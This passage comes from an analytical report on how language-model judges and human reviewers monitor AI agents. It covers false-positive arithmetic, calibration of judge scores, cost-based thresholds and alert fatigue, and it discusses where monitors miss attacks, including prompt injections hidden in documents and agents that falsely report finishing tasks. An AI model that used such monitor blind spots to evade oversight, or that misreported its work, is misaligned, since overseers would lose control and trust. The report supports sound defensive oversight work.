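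An organization might hope to work out the base rate from the number of alarms. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of language-model judges that check customer transactions, discusses a standard correction called the Rogan–Gladen estimator. In the terms used here, it is:

Base rate = (share of items flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

This fails when attacks are rare, because a small error in the false-positive rate can change the estimate by more than the actual number of attacks. In the example, the strict judge flags 5.609% of operations. If its operator believes the false-positive rate is 5.5% when it is actually 5.6%, the formula gives about 121 attacks a day instead of 10. If the operator believes it is 5.7%, the formula gives a negative number of attacks. StepShield measured the rate on only 108 clean runs, so the true value could easily be from about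 3% to 12%.

A low alarm count can be just as misleading as a high one. *Catching One in Five* reports a test in which the judge flagged nothing, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The correction cannot recover any of those defects from an alarm rate of zero.

Data from real deployments do not establish the base rate either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 2.4% of auto mode sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, but those sessions came from a pool that a safety system had already flagged. The same article reports that about 10% of sessions at the company Gusto included a denial, and presents this as evidence that the judge is useful. However, a judge with a false-positive rate of 0.4% would deny at least one action in about 10% of sessions with 26 checked actions each, even if none of the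 actions were harmful. According to SecurityBrief, OpenAI has acknowledged that it cannot yet confidently measure its monitor's miss rate on open-ended real traffic.

Alarms are also often related. If all 10 harmful operations are steps in one break-in, reviewers need to see only one of them to discover it. Assuming the judge's errors are independent, the chance of that is about 29% a day with the strict judge and over 99% with the lenient one. If the 10 operations are separate break-ins, the chance of discovering any particular one is about 3% with the strict judge and 41% with the lenient one.

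False alarms also repeat, for example when the same certificate job runs on hundreds of servers. Erbacher cites a survey of security executives at large companies in which 64% of alerts were redundant. If software could remove 64% of the false alarms without removing any alarms about real attacks, reviewers would see 0.94 attacks a day with the strict judge. With the lenient judge, about 150 alarms a day would remain, few enough for analysts to review them all.

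Assuming that analysts review alarms at random is pessimistic if the judge gives each alarm a score, because they could start with the highest scores. That amounts to raising the threshold until only 200 alarms a day remain. How much this helps depends on how well the scores separate attacks from false alarms.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested this on agents that wrongly report having finished a task. A simple statistical detector put 72% of these failures in the top-scoring 10% of runs. The best language-model judge put 13% there, barely more than the 10% expected by chance. If the two rankings improved the strict judge's queue by the same factors, reviewers would see about 2.4 attacks a day with the detector's ranking and 0.44 with the judge's. These estimates are rough because ranking false reports of success differs from ranking attacks.

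The calculation changes if the judge blocks operations itself and nobody reviews its decisions. The strict judge would then stop 9.5 attacks a day and the lenient one 8.3, but the strict judge would also block 5,599 legitimate operations a day, compared with 400 for the lenient one. In Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026, the agent usually has to retry only once after a false block. If each false block instead stopped a server from getting its certificate, the strict judge could do more damage than the attacks.

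### Why privileged operations make the problem worse

An overall false-positive rate is an average, so the rate for privileged operations can be much higher. Auto mode's 0.4% rate comes from 10,000 actions by Anthropic employees, presumably mostly ordinary coding. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Claude Code's checker had a 37% false-positive rate on authorized operations work.

Both figures could be true of the same judge. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 daily operations are privileged and that these include all 10 attacks. A false-positive rate of 37% on the 990 benign ones gives about 362 false alarms. An overall rate of 0.4% means about 400 false alarms in total, so the other 99,000 operations would produce only about 38. Privileged operations would then make up 1% of all operations but cause 90% of the false alarms.

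An analyst who used the average false-positive rate would trust alarms on privileged operations far too much. Attacks make up 1% of these operations. With a recall of 83% and the average false-positive rate of 0.4%, precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, would be 68%. With the true false-positive rate of 37% for privileged operations, precision is 2.2%. If recall were also 46%, as it was for the checker in Yang and colleagues' tests, precision would fall to 1.3%.

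The average false-positive rate also changes when a team does different work. If 20% of a system administration team's 100,000 daily operations were privileged, the same judge, with the same rates for each class, would raise about 7,300 false alarms a day instead of 400. Analysts who reviewed 200 randomly chosen alarms a day would see an average of 0.23 attacks, fewer than with the strict judge in the original example.

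The 37% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions. The true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 50%, and it would probably be lower for a team whose agents receive clear instructions. The general effect does not depend on that figure, though. Abbasi and colleagues found that one of their detectors, a statistical model, flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of "hard negatives", the benchmark's more difficult harmless sessions. At a 2% attack rate, 11.7% of its alerts would be real attacks if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, and 3.9% if all were hard.

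A high false-positive rate within one class also undermines judges that block without a reviewer. Auto mode hands control back to a person after three denials in a row. If errors were independent, a judge with a false-positive rate of 0.4% would deny three legitimate actions in a row about once in 16 million sets of three, and a judge with a rate of 37% about once in 20. The real chance is probably higher, because an agent that retries a blocked restart is likely to propose something similar.

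## Whether a judge's confidence scores can be trusted

Many judges give a score along with their verdict, such as a 0.9 probability that an operation is harmful. Software may use the score to decide what to block, and analysts may use it to decide which alarms to review first. The score's usefulness depends on both ranking and calibration. A judge ranks well if it gives harmful operations higher scores than benign ones. It is well calibrated if its scores match how often operations are harmful, so that about 90% of the operations it scores at 0.9 are harmful.

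A judge can have either property without the other, as these invented scores show:

| Operation | Truth | High-scoring judge | Constant judge |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Copying a private key to an unknown server | Harmful | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Installing a service that runs a thief's program | Harmful | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Renewing a certificate | Benign | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Deleting old logs on schedule | Benign | 0.84 | 0.50 |

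The high-scoring judge ranks the operations perfectly, so a threshold of 0.9 would separate the harmful ones from the legitimate ones. But it is poorly calibrated, because its scores average 0.90 and only half of the operations are harmful. The constant judge is perfectly calibrated, because it scores every operation at 0.5 and half of them are harmful, but its scores can't help anyone choose which operation to review.

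*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested a real judge that came close to the first pattern. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, classified texts by whether they contained a prompt injection. One set of about 150 attacks hid an instruction, such as an order to reply in another language, in an email or table. The judge gave these attacks an average score of only about 0.008. Yet a randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless document 91% of the time (an AUROC of 0.91).

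### Measuring calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of calibration. Researchers sort the items into bins by score, find the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of items that are harmful, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (items in bin / all items) × |share harmful in bin − average score in bin|

With bins 0.1 wide, the high-scoring judge's scores for the two harmful operations fall in the top bin. They average 0.95 and the fraction of harmful operations in that bin is 1, so the gap is 0.05. Its scores for the two benign operations average 0.85 and the harmful fraction is 0, so the gap is 0.85. Each bin holds half the operations, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.45. The constant judge's ECE is 0.

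The Brier score is the average squared difference between each score p and the truth y, where y is 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a benign one:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

This is (0.02² + 0.08² + 0.86² + 0.84²) / 4, or about 0.36, for the high-scoring judge and 0.25 for the constant judge. Lower is better on both measures, so both favor the constant judge. But an operator could fix the high-scoring judge by rescaling its scores. Rescaling can't make the constant judge tell operations apart, because it gives them all the same score.

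Many studies compute expected calibration error (ECE) by comparing the judge's confidence in its own verdict with its accuracy. Under this method, a harm score of 0.02 counts as 98% confidence that the item is benign.

When attacks are rare, a low expected calibration error (ECE) is weak evidence that a judge's scores can be trusted. If 10 of 100,000 operations are attacks, a judge that scores every operation at 0 misses all 10 but has an ECE of 0.0001. Biswas proves more generally that confidently missed attacks can add no more to the ECE than their share of all items.

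In the same study, Meta's small injection detector Prompt-Guard-2 had an ECE of 0.062 on a mix of 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents. On the attacks alone, its scores fell short of 1 by 0.907 on average. This shortfall does not strictly measure calibration, since even the perfectly calibrated constant judge would fall short by 0.5, but it shows that a detector can have a low overall ECE and still give attacks very low scores. The detector still caught 78% of these attacks because Biswas had set its threshold at 0.004, but it also flagged 14.5% of the harmless documents.

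### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

With calibrated scores, an operator can calculate the threshold from the costs of the two errors. Suppose an operation has probability p of being harmful. Flagging it is a mistake only if it is benign, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost of allowing it is p × the cost of a miss. Flagging is cheaper when

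(1 − p) × cost of a false alarm < p × cost of a miss

which rearranges to

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general formula for the threshold that also allows for losses from correct decisions. If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%, so the judge should flag many operations that are probably benign. Elkan gives the example of a bank, which may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

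The right threshold also varies between operations. If a harmless command that gets blocked only has to be retried, the threshold can be very low. If blocking a certificate renewal takes a shop offline and does a fifth as much harm as a missed attack, the threshold rises to 0.2/1.2, or about 17%. The formula assumes that each additional false alarm does the same harm, which is wrong when analysts have more alarms than they can review.

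Any confidence threshold implies how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm, even if nobody chose that ratio. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested alert triage in a simulated company modeled on Google's published infrastructure. The system automatically closed an alert if a language model called it benign with a stated confidence of at least 0.7. If that confidence were calibrated, the rule would close alerts with up to a 30% chance of being attacks. This makes sense only if a missed attack is at most 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm, which few security teams would accept.

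The model removed 90% of the false positives it reviewed, along with 31% to 44% of the attacks. A stricter policy required a confidence of 0.9 and sent the highest-risk alerts to analysts regardless of the model's verdict. This policy recovered about a third of the lost attacks. Canale changed both rules at once, so the result does not show how much the higher confidence requirement helped.

### When attacks are rarer than in the test set

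A score that is calibrated on a test set becomes far too high when attacks are rarer in real use. Suppose half of a test set is harmful and 90% of the items with a score of 0.9 are harmful, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only 1 operation in 1,000 is harmful in real use, the correction is

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / test base-rate odds)

The base-rate odds are 1 to 999 in the new setting and 1 to 1 in the test, so the odds of harm at this score become 9 to 999, a probability of 9/1,008, or about 0.9%. The same reasoning, applied here to a single score, showed through the precision formula that most alarms are false.

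| Score, calibrated on a half-harmful test set | Probability of harm if 1% are harmful | Probability of harm if 0.1% are harmful |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% |

If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should still flag operations with more than a 9.1% probability of harm. At a base rate of 0.1%, that probability corresponds to a test-set score of about 0.99. An operator who applied the 9.1% threshold to the uncorrected scores would flag operations with as little as a 0.01% chance of being harmful. The correction can improve the choice of threshold, but it doesn't change how the operations are ranked.

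*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives an equivalent formula and states its main assumption, which is that only the proportions of the classes change and each class looks the same in both settings. For a security judge, this means that the same share of benign operations must score around 0.9 in real use as in the test, and likewise for harmful operations.

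System administration can easily break this assumption, because its benign operations look more suspicious than most. If they score around 0.9 ten times as often as the test's benign items did, the probability of harm at that score is about 0.09% instead of 0.9%. The base-rate correction doesn't account for this difference. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of detectors for jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety rules), similarly warns that a threshold set on curated harmless prompts may produce a very different false-positive rate on real users' prompts.

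Biswas measured how large such changes can be, setting each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in one dataset. At the same threshold, a conventional detector called ProtectAI-v2 flagged 40% of harmless emails and tables, and 46% of harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks. The Qwen judge flagged only 0.1% and 2.9% of those two sets, but its miss rate rose from 31% on the original attacks to 80.5% on instructions hidden in documents. It still ranked those attacks well, so much of the problem was a threshold that no longer suited its scores.

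The correction also requires the new base rate, which operators rarely know. Saerens and colleagues estimate it from unlabeled data. Their method corrects every score using a first guess at the base rate, takes the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeats until the estimate settles. In one experiment with a small neural network, the method estimated 14.7% when the true rate was 10%. An older method, which for two classes is the same as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, gave 18.1%. The new method raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, so even a rough estimate helped. But 10% was the lowest rate in that experiment, and errors of this size would be far larger than a base rate of 0.1%.

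### Stated confidence and token probabilities

An operator can get a confidence score from a language model in two main ways. They can ask the model to state a number, or they can compare the probabilities it assigns to "harmful" and "benign" as the next token (piece of text) it generates. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model can be well calibrated on one and poorly calibrated on the other. Some commercial models don't reveal token probabilities, so their users have to rely on stated confidence.

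*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared the two on about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. The items are prompts, messages and descriptions of behavior, so this is evidence about content moderation, not about agents' commands. The six general-purpose models are also small and fairly old.

| Model | False-positive rate | Miss rate | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated confidence |
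|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 0.126 | 0.088 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 0.168 | 0.105 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 0.195 | 0.086 |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 0.197 | 0.166 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 0.127 | 0.040 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 0.368 | 0.189 |

All six models' token probabilities overstated how likely their verdicts were to be correct. Stated confidence was better calibrated for every model, but token probabilities were better at identifying the verdicts most likely to be wrong. Good calibration does not guarantee a good judge, since OLMo had the best-calibrated stated confidence but missed more than half of the harmful items.

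Llama's calibration error was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones, because it flagged most of the benign items with high confidence. An analyst who sorted alarms by such confidence scores would find many false ones near the top.

Hu also compared the models' expected losses from errors at different base rates of harm. If false alarms and misses count equally and at most 5% of items are harmful, OLMo has the lowest loss. At 5%, it would still make about 12 errors per 100 items, compared with 5 for a judge that never flagged anything. The models' usual verdicts suit a test set in which harmful items are common, so anyone using them where harm is rare needs a different threshold.

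Token probabilities also did better than stated confidence when few false positives were allowed. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) had QwQ-32B judge whether prompts and answers were safe, with thresholds set to flag at most 1% of safe items. Without a reasoning step, recall averaged 30.6% with token probabilities and 10.0% with stated confidence. Stated confidence caught no unsafe items on five of the nine datasets.

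Chegini and colleagues think the problem is that stated confidence takes too few different values. Suppose a judge gives 3% of safe items a score of exactly 95 and none a higher one. A threshold of 95 flags that 3%. A threshold of 96 flags no safe items, but it misses every harmful item with a score of 95. No threshold gives a false-positive rate of 1%, even if the judge ranks items reasonably well overall.

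### Reasoning can make the scores less useful

Asking a judge to reason before it answers usually makes it more accurate, but can push its token probabilities toward 0 or 1. In one of Chegini and colleagues' examples, the probability a model gave to a safe text being unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. In a version of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned for safety judgments, reasoning cut recall at a 1% false-positive rate from 40.0% to 13.8%.

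*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an extreme case from image and text moderation. A guard that reasoned before scoring gave 99.8% of items a score of practically 0 or 1. When false positives were limited to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. Raising the threshold doesn't help much if the false alarms already have scores close to 1.

In the QwQ-32B test, reasoning before answering raised recall with stated confidence from 10.0% to 15.5% but lowered recall with token probabilities from 30.6% to 16.8%. An operator whose judge reasons first therefore loses most of the advantage of using token probabilities.

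### Evidence from general judging tasks

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of recent models. It tested 14 models on choosing the correct answer from pairs of answers to questions on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, but didn't cover security or safety. For stated confidence, the expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from about 0.12, an average gap of 12 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, for Qwen3-235B to 0.74 for Mistral-Nemo. GPT-4o was right about half the time and had an ECE of 0.39. The more accurate models were mostly better calibrated.

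*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) also favors stated probabilities for calibration. On 490 pairs of answers, the average calibration gap per bin was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. Most of the token probabilities were above 0.8 or below 0.2. However, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that which method is better calibrated can depend on how researchers measure calibration, even when the answers are the same. An operator would have to test both methods on the operations the judge will review.

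### Changes in the prompt, the model and the setting

Small changes to a prompt can change the type of error a judge mainly makes. Hu's prompt offered the answers (A) for "flag" and (B) for "do not flag". Swapping the letters reversed a model's main type of error in 4 of 12 tests, for example from false alarms to misses. Rewording the instructions did so in only 1 of 12.

Telling a reasoning judge how certain it must be before flagging something can improve its results. When Chegini and colleagues told QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain, its recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 21.5% to 40.1% on one dataset. Its recall at that rate was still lower than when it judged without reasoning.

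Changing the model can also make an old threshold useless, much as it multiplied skill-vetter's false alarms. Using the same model for a different task can have the same effect. *UniGuard* (2026) found that an uncalibrated guard's confidence scores were not stable across kinds of input. Adding a calibration objective to the guard's training helped a threshold chosen on development data carry over to agent tasks it had not been tuned for.

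### Recalibration on labeled data

Temperature scaling is a common correction for overconfidence. It divides the logarithm of each score's odds by a number called the temperature, which is chosen to fit labeled examples. A temperature above 1 pulls every score toward 0.5.

In Hu's test, the best temperature was 2.7 for OLMo and 9.0 for Llama, which turns a score of 0.99 into about 0.85 for OLMo and 0.62 for Llama. This adjustment reduced each model's ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It did not change any verdicts, because scores above 0.5 stay above 0.5, and it did not change how the items ranked. Llama would therefore still flag 85% of benign items, but with scores closer to 0.5.

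Hu fitted each temperature on half of the items and tested it on the other half. Both halves came from the same benchmarks, so the result doesn't show that the adjustment would work on new content. The recalibrated scores would also be correct only for a test set that is half harmful, so an operator would still need to adjust them for the real base rate.

Labels from an organization's own operations would be better, but they would include few attacks. If 1 operation in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 contains about 10 harmful ones. An operator could add known attacks to the sample and correct for their higher share, but this works only if the added attacks resemble those the organization will face.

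### Matching alerts to the cost of mistakes

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, January 2026) applies the cost-based threshold to security alerts. It proposes showing analysts a calibrated probability, an uncertainty label and a recommendation based on the costs of the two errors. The detectors were logistic regression and a random forest, which scored records of network traffic, and the study used no language model.

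The experiment used fixed rules to simulate analysts. The baseline rule escalated alerts with a score of at least 0.5. A "misaligned" rule, meant to represent analysts who trust raw confidence too much, required at least 0.7. The "aligned" rule used calibrated scores and a threshold of 9.1%, which assumes that a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm.

| Detector and rule | Misses | False alarms | Total cost |
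|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression, baseline | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression, misaligned | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression, aligned | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest, baseline | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest, misaligned | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest, aligned | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The aligned rule cut costs by 83% for logistic regression and 93% for the random forest, but raised false alarms by about half. Much of this probably comes from the lower threshold, but the rule also changed the calibration, and the table doesn't show how much each change contributed. A third feature, which escalates alerts labeled highly uncertain, had no effect because that label applies to probabilities from 45% to 55%, all of which the 9.1% threshold already escalates.

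The traffic also contained many attacks, at least 32,490 judging by the misses in the table. Where attacks are rare, properly corrected probabilities would be much lower, so the same threshold would escalate far fewer alerts.

The simulation provides no evidence about how real analysts respond to confidence scores, because the researchers decided in advance how the simulated analysts would behave. Chowdhury and Tanvir left a study with human participants for future work. It would include 40 people, 25 from a university and 15 working in security or related jobs. Each participant would sort the same alerts with three different displays, and the researchers would record their errors and the time they took.

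## How people respond to a stream of false alarms

Chowdhury and Tanvir's simulated analysts followed fixed rules, so unlike real analysts, they could not become tired, bored or distrustful. Most of the evidence about real analysts comes from security operations centers (SOCs), which had too many false alarms long before language models.

### What analysts mean by a false positive

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), the best-known study of the problem, surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs, five of them in Britain. The title is misleading because the figure comes from one lead analyst, not a measurement. The analyst told the interviewers, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives," and added that the team still had to look at them.

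Other practitioners gave very different numbers. One survey respondent estimated that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another put it at 50 in 200. Of the 20 respondents, 14 agreed that their tools often produce false positives and 2 disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming and 4 did not. The researchers used the survey mainly to choose topics for the interviews and claim no statistical significance for its results.

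In the interviews, analysts distinguished between two kinds of alert that the usual definition counts as false positives. One is a faulty alarm, which goes off although nothing relevant to security has happened. The other is what an incident responder called a "benign trigger", where the tool correctly detects what it was built to detect, but the organization has a legitimate reason for it. One manager gave the example of a rule that looks for outdated versions of Java. The rule is always right, but it produces a huge number of alerts because many companies knowingly run old versions.

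Some alarms are hard to place in either group. The same manager had a customer who sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, and attackers try to insert it into websites, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The rule correctly matched the words it was written to detect, but they had nothing to do with a database.

Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that the 99% consisted mostly of benign triggers. Their evidence is also an opinion, and the incident responder who said that most alarms are benign triggers worked at a different SOC from the analyst who gave the figure. But the distinction may help explain why practitioners interviewed earlier by Kokulu and colleagues did not consider false positives a major problem. An analyst who thinks an alarm is correct but unimportant may not report it as an error.

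The two kinds of alarm also need different remedies. An engineer can fix a faulty rule, but an analyst can dismiss a benign trigger only if they know what the organization is doing, and often nobody has told them. One analyst described a sudden flood of unusual network traffic that the networking team, sitting at the next desks, couldn't explain. It came from a new security tool that someone had installed without telling the SOC.

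The certificate renewal would be a benign trigger for the rule that flags scripts that open private keys and then go online. A language-model judge that calls the same renewal malicious is wrong, because it was asked whether the renewal was a threat, not whether it matched a pattern. The analyst has to do the same checking in both cases.

People who receive many alarms don't always become dismissive. Some of the SOCs in the study monitor other companies' networks for a fee, and their analysts worried about looking incompetent or incurring fines if they missed something. An engineer said that most analysts were afraid not to report an alarm to the customer, so they reported many "to be on the safe side", which left the customer to deal with the false ones.

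### Four years of alerts at a supercomputing center

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides the measurements that the interviews lack. (This team is different from those behind the skill-hub and permission studies.) The researchers collected 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, which has thousands of servers and more than 17,000 users. They also obtained reports on 227 successful attacks over 20 years, 11 of them during the four years covered by the alerts.

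| Reason for the alert | Share of alerts |
|---|---:|
| Benign trigger | 48.91% |
| Attack attempt that failed | 27.37% |
| Unknown | 23.72% |
| Successful attack | 0.01% |

These shares seem to cover only the 14 million alerts from the last 20 months, judging by the number of benign triggers that Yang and colleagues report. About 41% of the benign triggers, or a fifth of all the alerts, came from internal scans and external penetration tests, which are legitimate searches for weaknesses.

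Explaining the alerts was laborious even in hindsight. The researchers went through each type with two of the SOC's analysts and had to write rules to recognize benign triggers, many of which the SOC had never documented. They still could not explain almost a quarter of the alerts.

Alerts fell from about 134,000 a day in the first period to 25,000 in the second. At Erbacher's pace of 12 alerts an hour, reviewing 25,000 a day would still take about 260 people working eight-hour days. Software had automatically blocked the source of about 6 million of the later alerts, but that left far too many to read.

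Successful attacks were even harder to spot than their 0.01% share suggests. Yang and colleagues could link alerts to five of the 11 attacks. Of those 1,154 alerts, 1,101 came from a single break-in through a database, and the other four attacks produced between 1 and 22 each. When someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, the only related alert was one of 24,921 alerts. Two more attacks triggered alerts whose logs were missing, and the remaining four apparently triggered none.

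Despite the excess of alerts, analysts discovered most of the successful attacks on the day they happened. But discoveries clustered in working hours, and the investigations that followed took 53 days on average. The center is a research institution with a partly open network, so a company's mix of alerts may be quite different.

*When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives more recent figures for alerts caused by AI tools, including coding agents that open shells and read credentials as part of legitimate work. Intezer, a company that sells automated alert triage, classified about 73,000 such alerts and called 94.1% of them noise. Another 5.8% showed a real risk, such as an agent running with its permission safeguards turned off, and 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, were real attacks. Intezer was classifying its own data on a problem that its product is meant to solve. The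 94.1% is a share of alerts, not a false-positive rate.

### Right verdicts without good reasons

Analysts can often tell a false alarm from a real one without being able to say why. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, tested 12 full-time analysts at a SOC in the German-speaking region of Europe. Each analyst got six cases based on real alarms the SOC had handled weeks earlier, and had to decide whether each alarm was true or false and write down their reasons. They could use their usual tools but not AI, and had 30 minutes in total, or five minutes per case, which matches Erbacher's pace.

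The analysts gave the right verdict in 60 of 72 decisions (83%). Only 22 of those came with a correct explanation.

The easiest case was a scheduled vulnerability scan. All 12 analysts recognized it as harmless, and 8 explained it correctly, because the SOC's asset database listed the machine as a scanner. In another case, developers' computers had made connections that a firewall rule specifically allowed. Eleven analysts judged this alarm false, but only one gave the correct reason. Some said afterwards that the activity had felt normal.

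Dismissing an alarm because the activity feels normal is risky, since a careful intruder will try to look normal too. It also leaves the next analyst with no evidence to work from, and an engineer can't turn a feeling into a rule that would stop the alarm from recurring.

An accuracy of 83% is also less impressive given that four of the six cases were false alarms, so an analyst who called everything a false alarm would have been right 67% of the time. In the two cases with real threats, the analysts dismissed the threat as a false alarm in 4 of 24 decisions. One of the weakest performers wrote, "action was prevented, it is OK," and finished in 18 minutes with high confidence.

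Confident or experienced participants didn't reliably give better explanations. One participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the worst, while another with a low opinion of their own SOC skills gave several good ones. The best three participants compared several log fields with the asset database and looked for related events. Many participants complained of missing information, but nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the database, and they hadn't found it under time pressure.

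*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes an older experiment in which people sorted alarms from a simulated intrusion detector (Ben-Asher and Gonzalez, 2015). The results suggest that general expertise helps people judge alarms accurately, but that knowing the particular network helps more.

Moosmann and colleagues do not generalize from the one SOC they studied. They held explanations to a strict standard, rejecting "this is suspicious", for example, because it is of no use to a colleague. The correct verdict is also open to question in one case, where a load balancer contacted a Microsoft address that Windows computers use to test their internet connection. They classify this as a trivial false alarm, but in a footnote they call it a true alarm because that machine should never have generated such traffic.

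### One dangerous command among many prompts

Developers who use coding agents face a similar stream of permission prompts, and have to pick out the rare dangerous request from a long series of harmless ones. These prompts are not quite alarms, because agents also ask about many actions that nobody suspects.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and some set broad rules to reduce the number of prompts they see. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex. That may be true, but the approval rate alone doesn't establish it, because a perfectly careful user would approve 99% of commands if 99% were harmless. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the design.

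A better test is to show people a command known to be dangerous, as Anthropic did in an experiment published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the commands to auto mode's classifier, which is a language-model judge.

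The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second line of defense. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so using both would have blocked 89.6% instead of 89.0%.

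Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change. Claude Code's users reject about 3% of ordinary prompts. The two groups are different, but testers late in a session seem to have been only slightly more likely to reject a dangerous command than users are to reject an ordinary one.

This could be called alert fatigue. Ndichu and colleagues define one component of alert fatigue as the drop in an analyst's accuracy between the start of a shift and a later time, which closely matches what Anthropic measured. The evidence they cite for such a drop in SOCs is mostly analysts' own impressions, so an experimental measurement is useful.

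However, fatigue within the session can explain only a small part of the failure. Testers already missed about 83% of the dangerous commands before they had seen many prompts. They may have picked up the habit of approving prompts in their normal work, or they may not have understood the commands. In either case, giving people fewer prompts per session would not be enough to make them good reviewers.

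The experiment also did not test what caused the decline. Testers may have become tired, learned that the prompts were always harmless, or hurried to finish. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from the rest, perhaps by giving the agent bigger tasks or approving everything quickly from the start. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomize the position of the dangerous command and vary the number and kind of prompts before it, which Anthropic doesn't report doing.

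The setting could have made testers more or less careful than usual. They were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose from a bad command. But they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published to justify making auto mode the default.

Anthropic also gives no false-positive rate for the classifier in the sessions behind the 89% figure. The earlier rates of 0.4% on ordinary traffic and 37% on authorized operations work leave a wide range of possible values.

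In Anthropic's data on flagged real sessions, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment, but a language model graded the harm, and users choose their own mode, so those who choose manual approval may do different work.

Finally, the testers saw a dangerous command with no warning attached. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people would treat a command that a judge had flagged as dangerous, which is the situation false alarms affect most.

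### The cry-wolf effect and rare targets

Psychologists describe two effects that could make people worse at judging alarms. In the cry-wolf effect, people who have experienced many false alarms trust the alarms less, so they respond more slowly or less often to the next alarm, even if it is real. The second effect is that people searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, even if no alarm has ever misled them.

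Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, demonstrated the second effect with email. Each participant handled 300 emails, of which 20%, 5% or 1% were attacks (60, 15 or 3 emails). Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed in the 1% group. Accuracy declined roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate, so halving the rate lowers accuracy by about the same amount whether it starts at 20% or at 2%.

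The study did not test attack rates below 1%. The logarithmic pattern would predict much worse performance when 1 operation in 10,000 is an attack, but that prediction is unreliable because the curve was fitted to three points and the rate is a hundred times lower than the lowest one tested.

As automation removes more attacks, the remaining ones become rarer and people become more likely to miss them, which Sawyer and Hancock call a "prevalence paradox". An attacker could exploit this.

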